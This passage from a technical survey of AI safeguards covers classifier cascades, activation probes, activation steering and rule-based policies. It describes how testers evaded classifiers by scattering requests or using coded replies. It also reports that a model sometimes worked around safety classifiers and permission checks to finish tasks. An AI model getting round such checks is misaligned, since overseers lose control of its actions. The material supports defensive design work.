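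Sharma and colleagues first tried prompting a model to act as the classifier. They switched to training classifiers because it let them fix weaknesses systematically and use less computing. In automated tests, a model guarded by the classifiers they considered practical to deploy refused more than 95% of unfamiliar attempts to get past its safeguards, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

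### Judging a reply together with its prompt

That system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Each has a blind spot that training cannot remove, because a classifier must give the same score to the same text.

Suppose a customer makes up three stories about a broken kettle and asks which one the shop would find hardest to check. The assistant replies, "The second one." Another customer asks which of three kettles is the quietest and gets the same reply. A classifier given only the replies must score both the same, so it gets one of them wrong. Giving it only the prompts would let it detect the dishonest question, but its score would be the same whether the assistant helped or declined.

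In tests, people got past the older design by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model reply in coded language. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of its prompt. A scattered request often becomes visible once the model starts to combine the pieces in its reply. The classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then assesses the growing reply in batches of tokens as the protected model writes. It reuses its earlier computations instead of rereading the conversation each time.

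The exchange classifier needed no special training because the existing prompt classifier worked well when given the whole exchange. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers because a larger model now had to read the replies, but testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt.

### Screening in two stages

A cascade cuts this cost by running a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one on only some cases. Kramár and colleagues define it with two thresholds, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, where *θ*₁ is the lower. Write *s* for the cheap classifier's score and *g* for the expensive classifier's verdict, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The verdict of the cascade is

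- 0 if *s* ≤ *θ*₁;
- *g* if *θ*₁ < *s* < *θ*₂;
- 1 if *s* ≥ *θ*₂.

The first classifier, which takes less compute, clears or blocks the cases it can classify with confidence and passes the rest to the second stage. If the blocking threshold *θ*₂ is higher than any score can reach, the first classifier can clear a case but can never block one by itself. Anthropic's cascades work this way.

The first classifier in such a cascade uses little compute and may flag far more requests than an operator could acceptably refuse. If it escalates a share *a* of harmless requests and the second stage blocks a share *b* of those, the cascade's false-positive rate is *a* × *b*. In Anthropic's production system, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing everything the first stage flagged would have turned away about 110 times as many requests, nearly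 all of them presumably harmless.

The first stage also has to flag generously, since the second stage never sees what the first one clears. If the first stage misses a share *m*₁ of harmful cases and the second stage misses a share *m*₂ of those that reach it, the cascade misses

*m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂,

which can never be less than *m*₁. With *m*₁ = 2% and *m*₂ = 5%, the total is 6.9%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold in their initial cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal tests.

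The average compute per request is *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the compute used by the first and second stages and *e* is the share of requests escalated to the second. In that initial cascade, both stages were language models. The first used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic was escalated. Taking *c*₂ as 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The obvious way to save more was to replace the first stage with something that needs less compute, such as a probe, which uses almost none.

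### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

To serve as a first stage, the probe has to score an answer while the protected model is still writing it. It must therefore produce a score at every token, but each exchange in the training data has only one label.

Two answers can begin with the same harmless paragraph even if only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If training applied each answer's label equally to all its tokens, the shared paragraph would be labeled harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The probe would then minimize the usual penalty for wrong predictions by giving the paragraph a 50% probability of harm, although nothing in it is harmful.

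Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They smoothed the scores, replacing each token's score *z*ₜ with the average over a sliding window of the last *M* tokens:

*u*ₜ = (1/*M*) Σₖ *z*ₜ₋ₖ, with *k* running from 0 to *M* − 1.

Like a rolling mean, this dampens stray high scores. They also weighted the penalty at each token by how strongly the probe suspects harm there:

penalty = Σₜ *w*ₜ × BCE(*ℓ*, *p*ₜ), with *w*ₜ = exp(*u*ₜ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/*τ*).

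Here BCE is the same penalty that trains an ordinary probe, *ℓ* is the label of the whole exchange, and *p*ₜ is the probability that the sigmoid function gives for *u*ₜ. When the setting *τ* is very small, nearly all the weight falls on the most suspicious token, and the weights become nearly equal when *τ* is very large. The researchers used *τ* = 1.

An invented answer of 120 tokens shows the effect. To keep the sums simple, the smoothed score jumps straight from one value to another.

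| Label and smoothed scores | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful; −4 for 100 tokens, then +4 for 20 | 3.35 | 0.02 |
| Harmless; −4 throughout | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless; −4 for 100 tokens, then +4 for 20 | 0.68 | 4.01 |

In the first row, the probe flags nothing during the harmless beginning and starts flagging when the harm starts, as a designer would want. Equal weights penalize it heavily for not flagging the beginning, while the softmax weights give that part less than 0.2% of the total. In the third row, the probe raises a false alarm, and the softmax weights make the penalty about six times as large. The larger penalty suits a layer that acts during writing, because a single flag stops everything after it.

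The same weights resolve the conflict over the shared paragraph. In the harmless answer, all the scores are similar, so the paragraph keeps its normal weight and training pushes its score down. In the harmful answer, the paragraph has almost no weight once the later tokens score higher, so training barely pushes its score back up.

On recorded attacks, the probe performed best with both the window and the weighted penalty, and worst with neither. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or much longer ones. The weighted penalty also beat a method from Sharma and colleagues that uses the highest score so far as the prediction. That method matches how a streaming classifier works, but each training step corrects only the highest-scoring token, which can make training harder. Once trained, the probe uses a moving average instead of the window, which requires storing only one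 number between tokens.

### Anthropic's four systems

The production system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 combines these parts. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score is

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

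For example, if the probe gives +3 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.15. That is just below a threshold of zero, so the outcome would match the classifier's score rather than the probe's.

| System | Design | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% |
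| Two-stage cascade | Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | Probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The compute figures are relative to the previous generation of safeguards, not to the protected model. If those safeguards added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the published 2025 version did, the production system would add less than 1%.

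The 3.5% compute overhead matches the formula's prediction. In the two-stage cascade, the larger classifier read 10% of the traffic and accounted for 23% of the 27.8 points of overhead, or about 6.4 points. Reading 5.5% of the traffic should therefore add about 3.5 points, which leaves no noticeable overhead for the probe. The earlier fall from 150% to 27.8% had more than one cause. Cunningham and colleagues credit the updated second-stage classifier alone with a threefold reduction.

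The system that uses the least compute refuses slightly more often than the two before it. The probe's tendency to flag harmless science questions may partly explain this. But the systems did not all guard the same model or run in the same period, so some of the difference could come from differences in traffic. The 0.050% figure comes from a month-long trial in which the classifiers scored real conversations without acting on them.

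The 0.073% refusal rate for the last generation comes from Anthropic's own rebuild of the older design. The original version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Comparing the new architecture's 0.05% with that figure makes the improvement in refusals look much larger than the comparison with the rebuild supports. The reduction in compute is the clearer gain.

### Why a probe and a classifier help each other

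Averaging two scores helps most when they go wrong on different cases. Suppose each score has a random error with variance *v*, and the two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average's error is

*v*(1 + *r*)/2.

With *r* = 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance. With *r* = 0.3, it removes 35%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared how a probe and two language-model classifiers ranked recorded attacks. The probe's scores correlated less with the small language-model classifier's scores than the two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three had learned from similar data. This is probably because the probe reads the protected model's activations, while the other two each process the text separately. Combining the probe with the small classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone, and the improvement was larger than from combining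 the two language-model classifiers.

The researchers chose the best mixing weights on the same attacks they used to report results, which would normally overstate the combination's performance. This probably matters little here, because equal weights did almost as well. On the same data, a cascade of the probe and the small classifier was more robust than the small classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute.

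### The Gemini cascade

Google's study of requests for help with cyberattacks found a similar pattern. Besides probes, Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a classifier, with a fixed prompt and no special training. Its errors were quite different from those of their selected probe:

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
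| Suspicious-looking security questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Requests disguised by published methods missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Red-team prompts missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The cascade used the probe's decision when its score was very high or very low and sent the other cases to Flash. When it sent about 8% of cases, its weighted error was lower than that of either classifier alone. A cascade that cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. Past the share that gave the lowest error, sending more cases to Flash raised the error again, presumably because the probe was right more often than Flash on cases with extreme scores.

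Unlike Anthropic's cascades, this one lets the probe flag a request without a second-stage check. A simple version sends every case within a fixed distance of the probe's normal threshold to the second stage. Kramár and colleagues got better results by setting the upper and lower thresholds separately, since false alarms and missed attacks aren't equally harmful.

They caution that the error bars are wide and most of the operating points overlap, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain. They also drew the cost curves by trying different thresholds on the test data, but did not consider this a problem because there were so few settings to vary. The study gives stronger evidence that a cascade can match a language model at a small fraction of the cost than that it can outperform one.

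As the second stage, Flash gave better results than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. Used alone, Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash on the security questions but missed more attacks of every kind. A prompted model of this sort returns only a verdict, so it has no threshold to adjust when it is too lenient.

### Classifiers in current products

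Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two sets of safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, which allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the previous version, describes the cybersecurity safeguard. A probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity to a trained classifier. The verdicts of the probe and the classifier together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks by agents because it believes these are what make widespread abuse possible.

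When the classifiers block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. This makes a false positive less harmful, since an honest programmer still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. The fallback also makes Fable 5.1's performance on cybersecurity tasks almost the same as Opus 4.8's, because the classifiers fired consistently across all the capability tests.

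These safeguards trigger much more often than the ones in the table of four systems. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said they triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). This figure is not directly comparable with 0.05% of traffic, because a session can hold many requests and the safeguards cover more subjects. But Anthropic also tuned them conservatively, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5.

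Much of the difficulty is deciding what to block. Fable 5.1 lets users look for security flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source. The policy intentionally blocks some people who have good reasons to search compiled programs. These cases don't count as false positives, because the classifier has applied the policy correctly.

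Anthropic also reports rare cases of internal use in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These and some related behaviours together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A control layer around a capable agent therefore has to prevent the model, as well as its users, from bypassing it.

OpenAI's system cards from 2025 describe a cascade whose first stage screens by topic. Cunningham and colleagues quote the GPT-5 card, in which a fast classifier flags content related to biology, and only flagged content goes to a second check that takes more compute. They contrast this with their own first stage, which screens for attempts to get past the safeguards. Anthropic's later description of its cybersecurity probe sounds closer to OpenAI's approach.

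Detecting a topic is simpler than detecting harm, but a topic filter saves money only if the topic is rare. At the online shop, a first stage that escalated every message about refunds would send much of the traffic to the second stage, because the assistant is there to handle refunds.

For Gemini, where Google already runs probes, Kramár and colleagues present the cascade as an experimental result.

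### A cascade at a delivery company

*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how DoorDash, a delivery company, uses the same structure to screen millions of messages a day between customers and couriers. People write these messages, so the system is not a control layer around a language model, but the problem of cost is the same.

The original version had three stages. A free moderation service with an extremely low threshold cleared about 90% of messages. A fast language model examined the rest, leaving only 0.2% for a slower, more precise model. That model scored each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. If a customer's message scored 4 or more in at least two categories, the courier could cancel the order.

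After several months the company had about 10 million data points, which it used to train a small model of its own. The new model replaced the first two stages and now handles 99.8% of messages by itself, usually in under 300 milliseconds. Messages it flags can take up to three seconds, so nearly all the delay falls on messages that might be abusive. A business can thus start with an expensive cascade and use it to collect the data for building a cheaper one.

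Pereira reports that low- and medium-severity safety incidents have fallen by 50% since the launch. The account gives no comparison group, and SafeChat also screens images and calls, so the two-stage text filter may account for only part of the drop. Pereira also doesn't report what share of abusive messages the small model clears. The 99.8% figure measures only how rarely the company has to pay for the precise model.

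## Components that steer the model's activations

Blocking a reply suits the shop owner's fourth requirement, because a reply that helps with fraud should not go out. It suits the fifth less well, because an assistant may drift out of its role over forty messages without writing any one reply worth blocking. Steering is meant to correct the next reply, which the owner would prefer to withholding it.

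### Reading activations and changing them

A steering component replaces an activation vector *h* with a new vector *h*′. Every later layer then computes from *h*′, and the change also affects later tokens because the model reuses its earlier computations when generating them. A monitor, by contrast, computes a score from *h* and passes *h* on unchanged, so the model's output stays the same.

A customer can see a wrongful refusal and complain. When a steering component acts wrongly, however, the customer gets a slightly vaguer or less accurate reply, and the customer and the shop may both miss the error.

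Testing a steering component also takes more work than testing a probe. An operator can run a new probe over past conversations and count its errors, because the probe would not have changed what the model wrote. A steering component does change what the model writes, so the operator has to generate new replies and judge them.

### Finding a direction from contrasting examples

Most steering methods start from two sets of examples that differ in one trait. The shop might collect replies in which the assistant stays in its role and replies to the same messages in which it does not. It runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one model layer, and averages each set. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

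*d* = (average *h*, in role) − (average *h*, out of role), and *v* = *d*/‖*d*‖

The projection of an activation *h* onto this direction *v* is *ρ* = *v*·*h*. A high projection means the activation resembles the in-role examples in this one respect.

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), then *d* = (3, 4), its length is 5, and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2, 0) has a projection onto *v* of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2, and (1.5, 2) has a projection of 2.5.

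A direction that separates two sets of examples does not always control the behavior. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built directions for 67 behaviors in each of three small open models. Steering reliably changed the intended behavior for 52 of the 67 in two models and for 47 in the third. The hallucination probes in *Detection Without Correction* showed the same gap between separating examples and controlling behavior.

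### Four ways to change an activation

The simplest design is constant addition. It adds the same vector at every token, whatever the model is doing:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength. Researchers often call the method contrastive activation addition when the direction comes from matched pairs of examples.

Conditional steering makes the same kind of change only when some test comes out positive:

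*h*′ = *h* + *αv* if the condition holds, and *h*′ = *h* otherwise

A probe can supply the condition, or the component can compare the projection with a boundary *b*. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, introduced two designs of the second kind, in which the size of the push also depends on the token. When *ρ* < *b*, one moves the projection to a fixed target *t*, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

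- target: *h*′ = *h* + (*t* − *ρ*)*v*
- mirror: *h*′ = *h* + 2*α*(*b* − *ρ*)*v*, where *α* = 1 gives an exact reflection

Capping, the third design, raises a low projection to the floor *b* and no further:

*h*′ = *h* + max(*b* − *ρ*, 0)*v*

With a floor of 2.0, capping raises a projection of 1.2 by 0.8 and leaves a projection of 2.5 unchanged. In the two-number example, (2, 0) becomes (2.48, 0.64), whose projection is 2.0. The part of the vector at right angles to *v* stays the same. Constant addition with a strength of 0.8 would raise both projections, including the one already above the floor.

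The next table compares the projection after steering under each design, using a boundary of 2.0, a target of 3.0 and a constant of 0.8.

| Projection before steering | Constant addition | Target | Mirror, *α* = 1 | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Adding a constant corrects the activation that is furthest off by too little and changes the one that needed no correction. The target design makes a large change even when a token's activation only just misses the boundary (1.9 becomes 3.0), while the mirror design and capping change it very little.

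All these formulas apply at one model layer, and none takes account of what the following layers do with the change. Feedback control does. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, set a target at every model layer and recompute the correction each time from the error they measure there. At layer *k*, the target is

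*t*ₖ = *λ*‖*d*ₖ‖

where *d*ₖ is the difference between the averages at that layer and *λ* is a single strength setting. The target scales with *d*ₖ because the same trait can produce a much larger difference at some layers than at others. The correction is

*u*ₖ = (*t*ₖ − *v*ₖ·*h*ₖ) *K*ₖ*v*ₖ

The term in brackets is the error. The matrix *K*ₖ converts this error into a push that accounts for how later layers will transform it. Skifstad and colleagues compute these matrices in advance by treating each model layer as approximately linear and minimizing a weighted sum of the remaining errors and the size of the pushes. Control engineers call this a linear quadratic regulator.

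If *K*ₖ left the difference between the target and the projection unchanged, a target of 2.0 would give a push of +0.8 for a projection of 1.2 and −0.5 for a projection of 2.5. Feedback control therefore holds the projection near a target value, whereas a cap only stops it from falling below a minimum. If the first push overshot, a fixed plan would still apply its next push at the next layer, but the feedback formula would reverse direction.

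Skifstad and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the projection can end up from its target. The projection is a number inside the model, and only tests of behavior can settle how closely the model's behavior follows it.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) is the most relevant study for the shop's fifth requirement. It looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character as a helpful assistant.

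The researchers listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation) for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A second model screened out replies in which the first did not take on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and for replies in the model's ordinary character. The axis is the ordinary average minus the average over the roles that the model fully adopted. They computed an axis at every layer of the model.

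Searching instead for the main way the roles differ from each other, without using the ordinary replies to define it, gave nearly the same direction in all three models studied. Consultants and reviewers lie towards the assistant end of this direction, and ghosts and bards lie towards the other. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name and a birthplace.

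In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in discussions about the model's own nature. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how that position changed since the previous reply. Drift thus seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on a gradual build-up over the conversation, although earlier messages also shape what users write next.

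To set the cap, Lu and colleagues collected 912,000 projections for each model from the recorded replies. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving capabilities. They report that the average ordinary assistant reply is also at about the 25th percentile.

Capping a single model layer did not produce a useful effect, probably because each layer adds its own output to the vector it receives, so later layers can put back what the cap removed. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

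The test used 1,100 prompts written to get harmful answers by giving the model a different character. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence held steady, and a few rose slightly.

Without any defense, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%, so capping could not be the only safeguard against people who use them. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same tests, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is. They did not test reasoning models or any of the leading commercial models.

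In one conversation, a user asked Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. The model gave unethical advice in character without the cap, but with it, the model still played the broker while refusing or suggesting lawful alternatives. A shop would similarly want its assistant to keep its name and manner while declining inappropriate requests.

### Steering against a hostile system prompt

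Three months later, Herbster and colleagues tested steering in a case where written instructions cannot help because the instructions are the problem. In one set of system prompts, they told Llama 3.3 70B that it had made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and that it should deflect questions about the mistake, which the affected user then asked. In another set, they told the model to be dismissive towards people in distress.

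They derived the honesty direction from 50 scenarios and tested it on 112 others. A separate language model scored each reply from 0 to 100. At their best settings, constant addition, the target design and the mirror design all raised honesty to between about 62 and 77, and compassion to between about 71 and 78. The designs differed mainly in the damage they did elsewhere:

- Constant addition lowered the scores on all three tests of general capability, even at the strength chosen as best. It also made the model repeat itself most in long conversations.
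- The target design preserved capability when steering for compassion but not when steering Llama for honesty.
- The mirror design preserved capability best and repeated itself least.

The honesty direction also worked outside the setting it came from. On MASK, a public test of whether models state what they believe, the target design raised Llama's honesty from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror design to 75.5%. In a game where two hidden impostors lie to the other players, steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target design and to 80% with the mirror design.

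The researchers also applied the direction to a copy of Llama that had become less honest after further training on risky financial advice. With the target design, its score on MASK rose from 46.2% to 79.4%, well above the original model's 56.3%. Exceeding the original level is welcome for honesty, but a similar increase in a trait such as caution could produce an assistant that hedges every answer.

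### Does one setting keep working?

A deployed component has to run at one strength on whatever arrives. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, fixed the strength of each method once, on separate data, and then applied three checks:

1. Control: steering must raise the average probability of the intended answer by at least 0.15, to at least 0.70. It must also improve accuracy by at least 5 percentage points and stay within a limit on variance.
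2. Usefulness: accuracy on unrelated tests may fall by at most 2 percentage points.
3. Robustness: when the researchers alter the form or framing of the input, the method must keep at least 80% of its score, even in the worst case.

The paper reports full results for refusal, with two steering methods tested on each of four models. All eight combinations failed the first of the three checks. Contrastive activation addition passed the usefulness check on every model, while the other method, which takes its direction from a trained linear classifier, failed it on all four.

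Steering can fail the first check and still have an effect. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, contrastive activation addition raised the probability of the intended answer from 0.65 to 0.77, but this gain was too small to pass the check.

The robustness check favors methods that start with low scores. The harshest alteration pushed nearly every score to about 0.5, which is chance on questions with two options, and these older models may have been unable to read the altered text. A method that starts at 0.77 then keeps about 66% of its score and fails. The one combination that passed started at 0.58 and fell to 0.48, keeping 83% of its score. Ding and colleagues describe it as comparatively robust, but passing this check is weak evidence that steering survived the change.

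*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) tested how far constant addition could steer four models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each of seven behaviors, in both directions, the study chose the strongest useful setting that kept losses on three capability tests within a set limit, then tested that setting unchanged on new data. A setting held up if the behavior still moved in the intended direction and the losses stayed within the limit, both with statistical confidence.

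| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases in which any steering qualified | Settings that held up on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

The effect on behavior carried over to new data almost unchanged, with an average gain of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the data used for selection. Most failures at the tightest budget came from capability. Some probably reflect the strict statistical test, as Raj notes, because it is hard to rule out a one-point loss with a limited number of questions.

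The procedure protected performance only on the three tests it measured. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which it did not measure, fell by an average of 10.24 points. With only 64 problems, the loss was too small to distinguish from zero in 42 of the 56 cases, so the average is more informative than any single case. An operator who checks general knowledge before launch could miss a decline in arithmetic, which matters in an assistant that calculates partial refunds.

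Raj had measured behavior with two-option questions. In ordinary written replies, steering worked for some behaviors but not others. Sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, scored 2.29 without steering on a scale from 0 to 4. As intended, the score fell to 1.35 with steering against sycophancy and rose to 2.77 with steering towards it. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Some steered replies from Llama 3.1 never ended.

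### Side effects on other behaviors

Ong and colleagues measured how steering one behavior changes the others. They applied constant addition at five strengths to 96 prompts, sampled four replies each time, and had a language model score every reply on all 67 behaviors. This took about 128,000 replies per model.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a reliable side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions. These figures cover the full range of strengths at which the text stayed readable, so a component that uses only part of that range should cause smaller effects.

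A single dimension, running from brief replies to elaborate ones, accounts for about 64% of the variation in side effects. A company that steers a model toward helpfulness may therefore also get longer answers.

Ong and colleagues found that a new direction's similarity to the directions for other behaviors explains at most 23% of its side effects, so a safety check that considers only behaviors with similar directions can miss some. One reason is that two behaviors can affect each other in opposite ways. In Gemma 3 4B, steering for thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with reliable effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. No measure of similarity can predict both effects, because similarity is the same whichever behavior comes first. Low similarity to the refusal direction was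 not evidence of safety either.

Their own forecast takes the intervening model layers into account. From ordinary, unsteered replies, they fit a matrix *W* that predicts the activations at a later model layer from those at the steered one, and a linear probe *r*ⱼ for each behavior *j*. The predicted effect of direction *v* on behavior *j* is

(*Wv*)·*r*ⱼ

Among the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecast is too unreliable to replace testing, but with fewer than 2,100 ordinary replies, it could help an operator decide which behaviors to test first.

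### Steering compared with a written instruction

A company can also influence a model by telling it what to do. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared 23 methods for bringing a given concept into two Gemma 2 models' replies on unrelated subjects. They measured how clearly the concept appeared and eleven kinds of side effect, including loss of fluency, wrong answers and unnecessary refusals.

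No activation method produced a stronger effect than a written instruction without also causing more side effects. This comparison counted all eleven side effects equally, so the researchers also tried a million random weightings. The result held in more than 99.8% of them, and in 89% to 92% when a few side effects dominated the total.

The next table gives some results for the smaller model, relative to the same model without steering. All scores run from 0 to 2, and "other languages" is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A-PSR is a recent method that learns both a direction and how strongly to apply it to each token.

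| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference of averages, constant addition | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

A-PSR had the strongest effect of the three, so steering can have a stronger effect than an instruction if a company accepts its drawbacks. The simple difference of averages was worse than the instruction on every measure. Its side effects roughly doubled in languages other than English, so an operator who tests only in English would miss the increase.

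The comparison is limited evidence against steering as a safeguard, because Yang and colleagues measured how well a cooperative model can insert a topic. A control layer is meant for cases where the model does not follow its instructions, or where someone has replaced them with bad ones, as in the experiments of Herbster and colleagues. Also, none of the 23 methods was a form of capping. Even so, a company that only wants a friendlier tone or shorter answers should try asking for that in the prompt before changing any activations.

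### Is steering below a boundary nearly free?

Herbster and colleagues argue that a component that acts only below a boundary can, in principle, stay on all the time without reducing the model's capability. Most of the discouraging evidence does not directly contradict this, because Ding's, Ong's and Raj's experiments all used constant addition, which disturbs every token it reaches. The mirror design and capping both left general test scores largely intact.

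But the argument assumes that ordinary activity stays above the boundary. In Llama 3.3 70B, text unrelated to honesty often fell near or below the honesty boundary, which is why the target design reduced the model's capability. The mirror design used the same boundary with little loss, presumably because it makes only small changes to tokens just below it.

The effect of a cap depends heavily on where its boundary is set. Suppose ordinary projections follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. A cap two standard deviations below the average acts on about 2.3% of tokens, and its push, averaged over all tokens, is 0.0085*σ*. A cap at the average acts on half of all tokens, and its average push is 0.40*σ*, about 47 times as large.

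The floor in the Assistant Axis study was close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. If projections for single tokens spread around that average in the usual way, the cap was constantly changing ordinary replies. In that case, test scores stayed steady because the changes did little harm on those four tests, not because the cap was rarely active. Raj's mathematics result is a reason to use more than four tests.

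An operator can check this before launch, without generating any text, by running ordinary conversations through the model and measuring the share of tokens below the boundary and the average push they would receive. If both are tiny, the defenders' argument holds for that model and traffic. Otherwise, the component is closer to constant addition than its formula suggests and needs the same broad testing.

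### Keeping the shop assistant in its role

The Assistant Axis would help the shop with only part of its fifth requirement. A lonely customer who starts by asking about a broken kettle may end up treating the assistant as a confidant. Lu and colleagues found drift in conversations like this, and capping made the model suggest contact with other people instead of presenting itself as the user's only companion.

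But the axis measures closeness to a general assistant, not to a shop assistant. Of the roles the researchers tried, "generalist" was among the closest to the models' ordinary character, and requests for help with code kept the models near the assistant end. A customer who asks the refund assistant to debug a spreadsheet would therefore not trigger the cap, even though the request is outside the assistant's job.

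The shop would need its own direction for that, built from replies that stick to orders and refunds and replies that stray from those topics. The on-topic replies would probably also be shorter, since refund answers are usually short. The direction would then encode brevity too, and steering along it might cut explanations that customers need. The shop could reduce this problem by matching the lengths of the examples, but it would still have to test the finished component on long conversations and refund calculations, and in every language its customers use.

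A simpler plan is to state the role clearly in the system prompt and use the direction only for monitoring. When the projection falls, the harness could repeat the role or hand the conversation to a person. Lu and colleagues suggest using the projection as a live measure of drift, although they did not test reminders. Their results give some reason to expect reminders to work, because the latest message has a strong influence and ordinary practical requests brought a drifting model back. If reminders failed, the shop could add a mirror design or a cap, with the boundary well below the projections of its normal conversations.

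## Hard-coded rules and verified policies

The shop owner's second and third requirements, the daily refund limit and the customer's confirmation, depend more on amounts and records than on the meaning of a conversation. Ordinary code can add up the day's refunds exactly and compare the total with $200, whereas a probe or guard model would score each refund and get some wrong.

A rule is exact only about what it reads, however, and designs differ in how closely that input matches what the owner cares about.

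| Design | What it reads | Who writes it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | The text of a message | A developer, as a list of words or patterns | Different wording |
| Dialogue flow | A label that a language model gives the message | A developer, as a script | A wrong label, or a message that no script covers |
| Policy language | A proposed tool call and facts about it | A developer or security team, sometimes with a model's help | A faulty check, or a case nobody foresaw |
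| Verified policy | The call, trusted records and earlier events | Specialists, who also prove that the checker works | False records, a route around the checker, or a wrong policy |

### Keyword and pattern filters

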